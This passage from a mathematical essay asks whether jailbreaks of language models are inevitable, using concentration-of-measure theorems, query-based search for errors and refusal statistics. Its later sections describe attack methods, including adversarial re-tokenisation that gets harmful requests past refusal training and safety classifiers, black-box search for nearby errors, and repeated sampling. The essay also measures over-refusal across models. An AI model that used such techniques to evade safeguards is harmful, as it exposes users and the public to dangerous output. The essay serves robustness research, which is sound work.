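| 100,000 tokens | about 666 (0.67%) | about 1,017 (1.0%) |

The number of changes grows only with the square root of the prompt's length, so the share of tokens that must change shrinks as the prompt gets longer. At 100,000 tokens, the length of a book, fewer than one token in a hundred has to change. For one-line requests, the guarantee is almost worthless. At 20 tokens it allows nine substitutions, which are more than enough to turn a harmless question into an unrelated harmful one, so an error on some prompt within that range is unsurprising.

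Better training increases the distance only slowly, because the error rate enters the formula through the square root of a logarithm. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the figure for 1,000 tokens only from 67 to 102. Cutting it by a further factor of 1,000 would raise the figure to about 120.

The formula gives an upper limit. Errors can be much closer, as in the seven-bit example, but not always. Suppose each token is equally likely to come from either half of the vocabulary, and a classifier errs only on prompts with unusually few tokens from the first half. This reproduces the Hamming ball, so with 1,000 tokens and a 1% error rate, half of all prompts are at least 37 changes from an error. So no proof that covers every product distribution could lower the figure of 67 below 37.

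An evenly spread point in the cube also has independent coordinates, each with infinitely many possible values. Shafahi and colleagues use a closely related inequality for their theorem about changed pixels. If a class has peak density $U$ and the classifier gives its label to at most half of the cube, then the share of the class that the classifier mislabels, or that an attacker can push into another label by changing at most $\epsilon$ pixels, is at least

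$$1 - 2U e^{-\epsilon^2/n}.$$

For pictures of 10,000 pixels and a class spread evenly over half of the cube, changing 245 pixels is enough to cause an error on 99% of the class. This theorem uses the size of the class, while the token formula uses the size of the error region. The token formula is more useful for prompts because nobody knows what share of all token strings should be refused.

### Concentrated spaces in general

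Bit strings, token strings and spheres are all special cases of a theorem that Mahloujifar and colleagues proved for any space with a distance and a probability distribution. They describe the space by its concentration function,

$$\alpha(b) = 1 - \inf\{\mu(E_b) : \mu(E) \ge 1/2\},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs and $E_b$ is the set of inputs within distance $b$ of $E$. Take any set that holds at least half of the probability. Then $\alpha(b)$ is the largest share of inputs that can still be farther than $b$ from it. In a concentrated space, $\alpha(b)$ is close to zero even for distances that are short compared with the size of the space.

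By the theorem, if a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error. If $\alpha(b_2) \le \gamma$ as well, then at least a fraction $1 - \gamma$ of inputs lie within $b_1 + b_2$ of an error.

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Suppose that at most half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error, and let $S$ be the rest. $S$ holds at least half of the probability, so at most a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of inputs lies farther than $b_1$ from $S$. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error lies within $b_1$ of a member of $S$. This contradicts the definition of $S$, whose members are all farther than $b_1$ from every error. The second part follows because the neighbourhood from the first part holds more than half of the probability, so extending it by a further $b_2$ covers all but a share $\gamma$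 of inputs.

This proof needs only a rough upper limit on $\alpha$, not the exact shape of the worst set, and mathematicians have found such limits for many spaces by quite different methods. This generality weakens the constant. For 1,000 independent tokens and a 1% error rate, the general theorem with a standard limit on $\alpha$ gives 73 changes instead of 67.

Mahloujifar and colleagues list spaces in which $\alpha$ falls fast enough to bring errors within a distance of order $\sqrt{n}$ when typical inputs are a distance of order $n$ apart. Besides product distributions, they include the set of all orderings of $n$ objects, such as a shuffled pack of cards, with Hamming distance and every ordering equally likely. The positions in the pack are not independent, because a card that appears in one place cannot appear in another. Concentration therefore does not require independence, so dependence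 between neighbouring words does not by itself refute the argument for text.

The theorem also holds for undesired events other than errors. Someone concerned only with harmful answers could define $E$ as the set of prompts that the model wrongly answers, excluding those it wrongly refuses. The error rate $a$ is then the probability that a random prompt from the chosen distribution is in $E$.

For long strings, a defender would need an extremely low error rate to keep errors at a distance proportional to the length. Suppose the defender wants half of all prompts to be at least a tenth of their length away from any error. By the product formula, the error rate must then be below about one in 570,000 at 1,000 tokens, and below roughly $10^{-836}$ at 100,000 tokens.

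Training examples are usually assumed to be drawn independently, which lets Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same mathematics to training. They treat a training set of $m$ labelled examples as a string of $m$ symbols, where each symbol is a whole example. Suppose that a deterministic learning algorithm, run on a random training set, has a 1% chance of producing a classifier with an unacceptable error rate. An attacker who sees the whole training set can make that outcome certain by replacing, on average, at most $\sqrt{(m/2)\ln 100}$ examples with other, correctly labelled ones. For a million examples, this is about 1,517, or 0.15%.

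### Finding the changes

The theorems so far show only that a nearby error exists. Finding it could still be computationally too hard for attackers, a possible defense that Shafahi and colleagues list. Two later results largely rule out this defense for product distributions.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave the first method that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities involved. The attacker works through the string from left to right and tracks the probability $p$ that the string would end up as an error if the remaining symbols were drawn at random. Before the first symbol, $p$ equals the error rate $a$. After the last, $p$ is 1 if the attack has succeeded and 0 if it has failed.

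At each position the attacker compares the possible symbols. If one of them would raise $p$ by at least a threshold $\tau$, he writes it in. If the symbol already there would lower $p$ by $\tau$ or more, he replaces it with the best one. Otherwise he leaves the position alone. Each replacement of the first kind raises $p$ by at least $\tau$, and $p$ cannot exceed 1, which limits how often he intervenes. At the positions he leaves alone, the small rises and falls in $p$ mostly cancel. With $\tau$ near $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a fairly high initial error rate, the attack succeeds after a number of changes proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

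The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. To reach an error for a share $\rho$ of strings, the proof allows an average of

$$\frac{2}{a}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

changes. With a 10% error rate and a target of 99%, this is about 14,600 changes in a string of 100,000 symbols. With a 1% error rate, the allowance is larger than the whole string until the string has about 212,000 symbols.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this weakness by measuring changes in $p$ as ratios. Consider a string of 1,000 symbols with an error rate of 1%, so that $p$ starts at 0.01 and $\tau$ is about 0.03. If the first symbol makes an error impossible, $p$ falls to 0 and the attack has failed, but the drop of 0.01 is too small to trigger a replacement under the old rule. Under the new rule, the attacker replaces a symbol whenever it would lower $p$,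 or another symbol could raise $p$, by a factor of at least $e^{\lambda}$. A fall to 0 always triggers a replacement, so an attacker who knew $p$ exactly would always succeed.

To count the replacements, follow $\ln p$, which has to climb from $\ln a$ to 0. Each replacement adds at least $\lambda$, and each position where the attacker keeps the original symbol costs at most about $\lambda^2/2$ on average. If $K$ is the average number of replacements, then

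$$\lambda K - \frac{n\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln\frac{1}{a}.$$

The best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(1/a)/n}$, which gives $K \le \sqrt{2n\ln(1/a)}$. For 1,000 symbols and a 1% error rate, the attacker intervenes when $p$ would change by roughly a tenth, and he makes at most 96 replacements on average. The existence proof bounds the average distance to an error by 48, so efficient search only doubles the limit. With an error rate of one in a million, the search needs at most 166 replacements on average.

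In practice the attacker must estimate $p$ by completing the string at random many times and counting the errors. The method stops if $p$ becomes too small to estimate, but Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens. The full method succeeds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and takes time polynomial in $n$, $1/a$ and $1/\delta$. Polynomial time can still be impractical. For 1,000 symbols, a 1% error rate and a 99% chance of success, the settings in the proof require about $10^{29}$ samples at a single position. An actual attack could probably use far fewer, but the theorem does not establish how many.

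Both methods treat the classifier as a black box, so the attacker needs no knowledge of its internal workings. He does need to be able to

- submit any string and get the classifier's answer;
- learn the true label of any string, so that he can tell whether the answer was an error;
- draw random samples from the distribution of inputs.

For a language model, the first requirement means unlimited queries to the system, including on strings that look nothing like the original prompt. If replies are random, each query must also be repeated often enough to estimate which side of the threshold between "refuse" and "comply" the prompt is on. The second requirement calls for a reliable judge of every decision, and people disagree about many of them. A company that limits queries or bans suspicious accounts could block this search without making its classifier more accurate.

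The queries on distant strings are essential. Suppose that a string of 10,000 bits has 5,100 ones and that the errors are the strings with fewer than 5,000. An error is 101 flips away. But if the attacker flips 101 bits at random, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the number of ones typically changes by only about 10. He would do better to flip only ones, but he can't if he doesn't know which value of each bit leads towards an error. Etesami and colleagues hid this direction at random and proved that an attacker who tests only strings near the original needs exponentially many queries, as does one who fixes all his queries in advance. Their own method avoids the problem by using random completions to find which way each symbol pushes the result. Nearly all of those completions are far from the string that the attacker finally submits.

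Etesami and colleagues also extended the method to sequences in which each symbol depends on the ones before it, as in text generated by a language model. The attacker can override a token as it appears, and the model then generates the next token from the altered text. The same limit of $\sqrt{2n\ln(1/a)}$ applies to the average number of overrides. However, one override can change everything that follows, so the finished text may differ from what the model would otherwise have written in far more places than the attacker changed. The result therefore applies to steering a text during generation and, unlike the product version, does not show that a finished prompt has an error within a few substitutions.

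Computational hardness can still protect a system whose errors are extremely rare, because the search time is polynomial in $1/a$. If prompts are random thirty-token strings, $1/a$ is $10^{150}$ for the model that fails on only one of them, so the theorem gives an attacker no practical way to find the failure.

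## Whether real prompts meet the theorem's assumptions

If the tokens in 1,000-token prompts are independent and a classifier errs on 1% of those prompts, at least half of the prompts are within 67 token substitutions of one it misclassifies. But tokens in real text depend on each other. After "Los", for example, the next token is very likely to be "Angeles". The result also depends on how the error rate changes with prompt length and on what counts as a small change. The related theorem about changed pixels also requires that the inputs not occupy too small a share of the space.

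### How much dependence the theorem tolerates

Characters in a text can depend on others several pages away. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) used language models to estimate how uncertain the next character is, given the characters before it. For many kinds of English text, the uncertainty kept falling until the context was at least 10,000 characters long. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports the mutual information between symbols, which is the number of bits that one symbol reveals about another. In natural languages, it is about 2 bits for neighbouring symbols and still between 0.1 and 0.5 bits for symbols 512 places apart.

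Dependence alone does not rule out concentration. The distribution of a shuffled pack of cards is concentrated, although the positions are not independent. In *Concentration of Measure without Independence*, Kontorovich and Raginsky (2016) say that weak dependence can take the place of independence, which they describe as the common theme of such results. They add that mathematicians understand the dependent case much less well.

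The simplest case is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before. Let $\theta$ be the largest difference that the current token can make to the probabilities of the next one, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (no overlap between the possible next tokens). Marton (1996), in *Bounding d-Distance by Informational Divergence*, proved an inequality under which the distances for independent tokens grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-\theta)$. With $\theta = 0.9$ the factor is ten, so the limit for a 1,000-token prompt rises from 67 substitutions to about 666, or two-thirds of the prompt. For a 100,000-token prompt, the limit is about 6,660 substitutions, or 6.7%. The effect therefore still occurs under strong dependence of this kind, but only in longer strings.

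Text has a longer memory than a Markov chain. For such sequences, Marton compares two histories that agree on their last $k$ tokens but may differ before that. Let $\gamma_k$ be the largest effect that the earlier differences can have on the next token's probabilities. The theorem requires $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots$ to be less than 1, which Marton calls "a very strong mixing condition". Prompts don't come close to meeting it. Suppose a prompt starts with a password, continues with 500 tokens of other text and then repeats the password. The repeated password depends almost entirely on text about 500 tokens back, so $\gamma_k$ is close to 1 for every $k$ up to about 500.

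Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method*, measure dependence in a different way. Keep everything before position $i$ fixed and change the token at $i$. Then $\eta_{ij}$ is the largest effect this can have on the distribution of the whole text from position $j$ onwards. For any function $f$ that changes by at most 1 when one token changes, and has average $m$, they proved that

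$$\Pr[|f - m| \ge t] \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2n\Delta^2}\right), \qquad \Delta = \max_i \Big(1 + \sum_{j>i} \eta_{ij}\Big).$$

Independent tokens have $\Delta = 1$. If a token's influence ended after nine more tokens, $\Delta$ would be at most 10, and errors would still lie within a distance of order $\sqrt{n}$. But a prompt that starts "Translate this French" continues quite differently from one that starts "Translate this German", and the difference lasts to the end of the passage. This makes $\Delta$ close to $n$, and the right-hand side is then greater than 1 even for $t = n$, so the inequality gives no information.

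These are all worst-case conditions, so a single unusual history can break them, however rare it is. They are also sufficient for concentration but not necessary, so prompts could fail every one of them and still be concentrated.

### Half English, half Chinese

Kontorovich and Ramanan remark that dependent distributions without concentration are trivial to construct, and one such construction resembles real chatbot traffic. Suppose that half of all prompts are in English and half in Chinese, that every prompt has 1,000 tokens, and that the two languages share no tokens. Turning an English prompt into a Chinese one then means replacing all 1,000 tokens. Expanding the set of English prompts by any distance below 1,000 therefore adds no Chinese prompts, and the set still holds only half of the probability. The concentration function stays at one half at these distances, so the general theorem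 applies only to classifiers that are wrong more than half of the time.

For example, a classifier could err on 2% of the Chinese prompts and on no other string. Its overall error rate would be 1%, yet every English prompt would be 1,000 substitutions away from the nearest error. Real Chinese and English prompts share digits and some punctuation, which shortens the distance a little. A few prompts that mix the languages would make little difference, because concentration depends on how much probability lies between the Chinese and English halves of the distribution.

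In the example, the English prompts are protected only because that half has no errors. If tokens are independent within each language, the product formula applies to each half separately. With a 1% error rate in both, half of the prompts in each language are within 67 substitutions of an error. Making the English error rate much lower would increase the distance for English prompts only slowly. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds within each half because of concentration there, unless one half is almost free of errors.

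Real prompts may well be a mixture of many more parts, such as program code, legal documents and school essays. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) similarly explains why uncertainty falls slowly as context grows. It assumes that, at long range, a reader is still mainly working out which grammar the text follows, and that a reader who already knew the grammar would gain little from more context. If this is roughly right, much of the long-range dependence in text comes from the mixture, and each part could be concentrated.

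Austin (2017), in *Measure Concentration and the Weak Pinsker Property*, proved that every distribution on strings can be split into parts in this way. Apart from a remainder of small weight, each part is strongly concentrated. The number of parts is at most $Ce^{CE}$, where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the length and

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1, \dots, X_n).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average information in a random outcome, so $E$ measures the total dependence between positions. It is zero for independent tokens.

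The theorem is general, but its limit on the number of parts is too high to be useful for prompts. For the mixture of English and Chinese, with independent tokens inside each half, $E$ is $n-1$ bits, so the limit grows exponentially with length, although two parts are enough. The dependence is even stronger in ordinary text. According to the figures in *Learning to Learn a Language*, the entropy of a symbol falls from about 5 bits with the least context to under one bit with the most, so $E$ is at least about four bits per symbol. With so many parts allowed, each could be a single prompt, which is trivially concentrated, so an attacker would learn nothing from its concentration.

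### How few strings are text

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about changed pixels does not need independent inputs, but its guarantee weakens as the peak density $U$ of a class rises. To apply it to prompts, divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 100,000 equal slices, one for each token. A string of $n$ tokens becomes a small box in the cube, and replacing a token changes one coordinate. $U$ is then the probability of the most common prompt in the class, divided by the probability it would have if all strings were equally likely. For an attacker with $\epsilon$ substitutions, the guaranteed share of vulnerable prompts is

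$$1 - 2Ue^{-\epsilon^2/n}.$$

The size of $U$ depends on the entropy of text per token. If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely and independent, this entropy would be $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. *Learning to Learn a Language* gives a far lower figure of under one bit per symbol. Even if those symbols are single characters, a five-character token has less than 5 bits of entropy.

When the entropy is $h$ bits per token, the most common prompt has a probability of at least $2^{-hn}$, so

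$$U \ge 2^{(16.6 - h)n}.$$

For $h = 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about $10^{3495}$, since only about $10^{1505}$ of the $10^{5000}$ strings of that length are plausible text.

For a 1,000-token prompt, the bound becomes positive only when $\epsilon^2/n$ is greater than $\ln(2U)$, which is about 8,050, so the attacker would have to change more than 2,830 tokens. Using the sharper inequality behind the product formula would reduce this to a little over 2,000, still twice the length of the prompt. Longer prompts don't help, because the required number of changes grows in proportion to length. The bound would be informative only if text had an entropy above 15.2 bits per token, which is close to that of random strings.

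Shafahi and colleagues addressed this problem for images by adding random noise to spread out the data. The equivalent for text is replacing some tokens with random ones. Going from 5 to 15.2 bits per token would require replacing more than half of the tokens. The result would no longer be recognisable as a request, so this argument for inevitability does not work for prompts.

The calculation does not rule out the product formula, because the formula compares errors with the distribution of prompts, not with the set of all strings. Prompts made of independent tokens from a list of 32 equally common words would also have an entropy of 5 bits per token, and the formula would hold for them. The obstacle to applying it to real text is that the tokens depend on one another.

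### Error rates that shrink with length

With a constant error rate $a$, the product formula's limit on the average distance to an error, $\sqrt{(n/2)\ln(1/a)}$, grows more slowly than the prompt. But suppose that the error rate falls exponentially with length, so that $a = e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c$. The limit is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\cdot cn} = n\sqrt{\frac{c}{2}},$$

which is a fixed share of the prompt at every length. With $c = 0.02$ it is a tenth of the tokens, and with $c = 2$ it is all of them.

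Distances this large do occur, for example with the earlier classifier that errs only on prompts with unusually few tokens from the first half of the vocabulary. If the threshold is 40%, the probability of an error is at most $e^{-0.02n}$. A typical prompt has about 50% of its tokens from the first half, so an attacker has to replace about a tenth of its tokens to reach an error, as the formula allows.

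Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the share of the input an attacker must change goes to zero as inputs get longer, unless the error rate falls exponentially with length. If the error rate were $e^{-\sqrt{n}}$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, for example, an attacker would have to change, on average, at most 13% of a 1,000-token prompt and 4% of a 100,000-token one.

Marton also describes a weaker form of concentration, the blowing-up property, which covers some exponentially small error regions. For every small share $\epsilon$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, for large enough string length $n$, nearly all of the probability lies within $\epsilon n$ substitutions of any set with probability at least $e^{-\delta n}$. Marton expected this property to hold for many more dependent processes than the stricter inequality does. It fails for the English and Chinese mixture because half of the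 probability can remain more than $\epsilon n$ substitutions away from such a set.

Whether refusal errors shrink exponentially as prompts get longer depends on what causes them. If every sentence gave separate evidence about what the user wants, and the model weighed that evidence sensibly, errors could become exponentially rare. But a long prompt is often a pasted document followed by one short request, so the decision depends on a few words however long the document is. If some five-token phrase reliably makes a model answer wrongly, that phrase has more places to occur in a longer prompt. People also disagree about what a model should refuse, and a longer prompt does not necessarily settle those cases. The theorem's assumption that the error rate does not shrink exponentially therefore seems to be its most realistic one.

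Testing could hardly show that a model's error rate is low enough to keep errors far from its prompts. If a model made no errors on a million random test prompts, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about three in a million. Keeping errors at least a tenth of the prompt's length away requires a lower rate than that even at 1,000 tokens, and the required rate falls with every added token.

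### Substitutions, insertions and paraphrases

Hamming distance can be very large for trivial edits. Adding "Please" to the start of a prompt moves every later token by one place, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences almost everywhere. Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, so adding "Please" counts as one edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this distance for robustness certificates.

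For two strings of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never greater than the Hamming distance, because substitutions are among the edits it allows. If a theorem shows that an error lies within 67 substitutions, the error also lies within 67 edits. A defender's proof that no error lies within 67 substitutions, however, does not cover insertions. Jailbreakers like insertions because they can add text around a harmful request without changing it.

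Neither distance measures differences in meaning. *Adversarial Tokenization*, by Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, uses the pair "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a cake", another pair in which changing one word changes the right decision. If a classifier wrongly refuses the cake request, the bomb request is one substitution away from an error. That error counts under the theorem, even though it doesn't help someone who wants a bomb.

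A distance based on paraphrase would suit the attacker's purpose better. Under such a distance, an attacker could reword a prompt freely but could not change what it asks for. Prompts would then split into groups that each share one meaning, and no permitted change would lead from one group to another. Concentration fails here for the same reason as in the English and Chinese example, but with a vast number of separate groups. Any collection of groups that holds half of the probability has a neighbourhood no larger than itself.

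How many prompts are vulnerable then depends on where the errors fall. Suppose every request has 100 equally common wordings and a model errs on 1% of prompts. If it mishandles one wording of each request, every prompt has an adversarial paraphrase. If it mishandles every wording of 1% of requests, prompts for the other 99% of requests have none. Geometry makes neither outcome more likely, so successful jailbreaks by paraphrase must come from how models treat different wordings of the same request.

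If the rule were relaxed to let each rewording shift the meaning slightly, enough small shifts would connect the groups and might restore concentration. But the true label could then change over a series of rewordings, as it does between the bomb prompt and the cake prompt.

### The same text in different tokens

An attacker can also change the tokens without changing any characters. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which might be one token in a model's vocabulary but can also reach the model as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or letter by letter. A tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, normally produces only one of these, the canonical version. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text, and Geh and colleagues show a short string with 784 of them under Llama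 2's vocabulary.

Two tokenisations of the same string have a character-level edit distance of zero. Geh and colleagues therefore define a tokenisation distance in which inserting or substituting a token adds 1 and deleting one adds nothing. The distance from the single token "revolution" to the version split into four tokens is 4, and the distance to the version spelled out letter by letter is 10. The distance from the four-token version back to the single token is only 1. The general concentration theorem does not apply directly to this distance, because its proof requires the distance to be the same in both directions.

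Re-tokenisation is the clearest counterpart to invisible changes in images, because the text stays the same and so does the right decision. Geh and colleagues found that even randomly chosen tokenisations can get harmful requests past a model's refusal training. They got better results with a local search that repeatedly checks every tokenisation within distance 2 of the current one and keeps the one most likely to produce the desired answer. Such tokenisations also raised the chance of getting past separate safety models by 5–10%.

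Geh and colleagues point to a mismatch in training as the cause of these failures. Models learn to understand unusual tokenisations from their huge initial training set, but the later safety training uses much less data and does not cover them. Concentration of measure does not explain the failures. Ordinary prompts use the canonical tokenisation, so prompts with other tokenisations have almost no probability, and a theorem that starts from the error rate on ordinary prompts implies nothing about errors on these unusual ones.

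Results from Steger and colleagues fit this account. On six general question sets, unusual tokenisations lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so it still processed most of the text correctly. On puzzles about the letters inside words, uniformly random tokenisations cut a smaller Llama model's accuracy by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on randomly split tokens made its accuracy on these puzzles almost constant, however finely the testers split the text, although deliberately chosen tokenisations remained harder. A company can also remove the attacker's choice of tokenisation by accepting only text and running the tokeniser itself, but not for models that people run on their own computers.

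### Measuring concentration in prompts

Researchers have measured concentration for collections of images, and *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, devotes a category to these estimates. A literature search found no such estimates for prompts or other text.

The method that Mahloujifar and colleagues developed for images should also work for prompts. It requires a family of candidate error regions that are simple enough, along with their neighbourhoods, for results on a sample to hold for the whole distribution. For prompts of a fixed length, one such family consists of the sets of prompts with fewer than $k$ tokens from a chosen list. The neighbourhood of such a set under up to $b$ substitutions is exactly the set of prompts with fewer than $k + b$ tokens from the list. A researcher with a large sample of prompts would only have to count how many fall in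 each set, and the result would be an upper limit, as it is for images.

For a multilingual chatbot, a count of common English tokens would probably be low for nearly all Chinese prompts and high for nearly all English ones, with few prompts in between. Short and long prompts are also far apart, since turning a 1,000-token prompt into a 10,000-token one takes at least 9,000 insertions. The count would be more informative within one language, one range of lengths and one kind of request, where the argument from concentration might still hold.

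## Refusal as a one-sided classifier

Suppose that some kinds of prompts are concentrated, so that almost all prompts of those kinds lie near any set of non-negligible probability. The implications for refusal then depend on which set one starts from. A language model can safely refuse any prompt, whereas an image classifier has no label that is safe for every picture. A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, and all its mistakes are over-refusals.

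### The usefulness condition

The claim that every model has a jailbreak is therefore false as it stands. It needs a usefulness condition, for example

$$\Pr_{x}[\text{the model answers } x] \ge 1 - \beta,$$

where $x$ is a random harmless prompt and $\beta$ is the highest acceptable rate of over-refusal.

Even this condition does not make jailbreaks inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of harmless prompts and refuses everything else has no jailbreaks, and $\beta$ is tiny if the list covers nearly everything that harmless users type. A proof of inevitability needs another premise to rule out such a program. The geometric theorem for error regions assumes that the classifier makes some errors. A proof could instead assume that the defender has limited computing power, since nobody could store a list that long.

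Measured over-refusal depends heavily on which harmless prompts the testers choose. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several public test sets. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe questions in XSTest, where Llama 2 had refused 38% outright. On FalseReject, a newer set of safe prompts that look unsafe, the same six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

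Anthropic tests its models on harmful and harmless requests from the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. The table lists both error rates for four models, first through the API without a system prompt, then on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmful help, API | Harmful help, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
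| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the chatbot's instructions reduce harmful help and increase over-refusal. The reduction is much larger than the increase. With them, Fable 5.1 gives harmful help on 4.86 percentage points fewer of the harmful requests and refuses 0.34 points more of the harmless ones. The trade-off also appears between model generations. In tests of cybersecurity-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often.

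The figures in the table leave out guards, which can reduce a model's usefulness far more than its own refusals do. The June 2026 article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis benchmarked Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, went to the weaker Opus 4.8. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic then cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

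A single refusal rate cannot show whether a model refuses the right prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a still more tightly controlled organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

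Weidener and colleagues therefore also calculated Youden's J, the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, so a high score requires answering harmless prompts as well as refusing risky ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the risky prompts.

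### Refusal as the "don't know" class

Shafahi and colleagues noted that a classifier might escape their theorems by answering "don't know" on most of the space. For a language model, refusal is the equivalent of "don't know". Under the two-class definition, a prompt counts as "comply" only if the system is likely enough to provide what was requested. Almost all token strings look random and contain no request, so they count as "refuse".

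The theorem about changed pixels covers only a class whose region takes up at most half of the space, which here is "comply". For a random harmless prompt, it gives a lower bound on the probability that the model refuses the prompt or can be made to refuse by replacing a limited number of its tokens. It gives no bound for harmful prompts, because the region for their correct label, "refuse", takes up more than half of the space.

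The bound is vacuous for text because the peak density of text is so high. Even if text were spread out enough for the bound to work, it would show only that harmless prompts are fragile, which is expected because replacing enough tokens with random ones destroys any request. Someone could exploit this fragility by planting words on a web page so that models refuse to summarise it. This would inconvenience the page's readers, but it would not get anyone a harmful answer.

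One could also label random strings "comply", because the model replies to them without declining. "Refuse" would then be the smaller region, and the theorem would apply to harmful prompts. It would imply that most of them are near a string that the model does not refuse, again provided that the density were low enough. But that string could be gibberish that gets a harmless reply. Relabelling the gibberish changes which prompts the theorem covers, even though the model's responses stay the same.

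Measuring a set by the probability of its prompts, rather than by its share of all strings, avoids the problem of gibberish. Suppose that prompts have 1,000 independent tokens, that 1% of them are harmful and that a perfect model refuses exactly those. By the bounded-differences inequality, at least half of the harmful prompts are within 54 token substitutions of a prompt that the model answers. Answering those nearby prompts is correct, so their closeness to harmful ones is not evidence of a weakness.

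### The price of a safety margin

Answering a harmful prompt is much worse than refusing a harmless one, so a developer may settle for one-sided robustness. The model must then keep refusing a harmful prompt after any change up to a stated distance, but it need not keep answering a harmless prompt after such a change. The simplest way to do this is to refuse everything within that distance of a harmful prompt.

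Because of concentration, a model with a large enough margin must refuse many harmless prompts. If 1% of prompts are harmful and the 1,000 tokens are independent, at least half of all prompts lie within 67 substitutions of a harmful one, so a model with a margin of 67 tokens must refuse at least half of its users' prompts. If only one prompt in a million is harmful, a margin of 102 tokens has the same effect. This conflict between safety and usefulness doesn't depend on the model making errors, so it affects even a developer who knows the true label of every prompt.

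Tokens in real prompts are not independent, but a wide margin still means refusing harmless prompts. A margin of one word around "How can I kill a person?" already includes the harmless question "How can I kill a process?" Developers can reduce these refusals by protecting against fewer kinds of change. A defence called erase-and-check, for example, covers only tokens that an attacker adds to a harmful prompt.

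### Harmful prompts that get answered

The error-region version of the theorem applies more directly to jailbreaks, because it still holds when the only errors counted are harmful prompts that the model answers. Let $a$ be the probability that a random prompt is one of these. If the distribution is concentrated and $a$ stays constant as prompts get longer, almost every long prompt can be turned into such an error by changing a small share of its tokens.

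Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the rates in Anthropic's table hold for these prompts. Through the API, Fable 5.1 would then have $a = 0.0533/1{,}000$, or about 5 in 100,000. If prompts had 1,000 independent tokens, 99% of all prompts would lie within 118 substitutions of a harmful prompt that the model answers. On claude.ai, $a$ would be one-eleventh as large, but this distance would rise only to 126 substitutions.

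But the nearby prompt may ask for something different from the original. Replacing 118 tokens could turn a request for help with a cover letter into almost any short request. Diochnos and colleagues require only that the altered input be misclassified, whatever its true label. This is right for measuring errors, but an attacker usually has a particular goal. Someone who wants malware gains nothing if the nearest failure is advice about drugs. Errors do cluster by subject. Requests about illegal substances account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in harmful help through the API.

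One can try to repair the argument by taking one goal at a time. Let $E_g$ be the set of prompts that ask for a particular harmful thing, $g$, and get it. The theorem also applies to $E_g$, and the distance bound stays small even when such prompts are very rare. If tokens are independent and $E_g$ has a probability of one in a trillion, half of all 1,000-token prompts still lie within 136 substitutions of it.

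But the theorem gives this result only if $E_g$ has nonzero probability, which means that a jailbreak for $g$ exists. A free-choice attacker only needs to find that jailbreak, and has no reason to start from a given prompt, such as someone else's cover letter. The theorem therefore assumes what he wants to know, and adds only that the jailbreak is close to many prompts that don't interest him.

Restricting the changes to paraphrases of the same request would make the conclusion relevant to him, but concentration fails under that restriction.

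### Repeated tries

A prompt that counts as "refuse" may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. If the chance is $p$ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.5\%$, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 139 tries and a 92% chance within 500. The border between "refuse" and "comply" must therefore depend on how many tries the attacker gets. For the overall chance of success to stay below 1% over 1,000 tries, $p$ must be no more than about one in 100,000.

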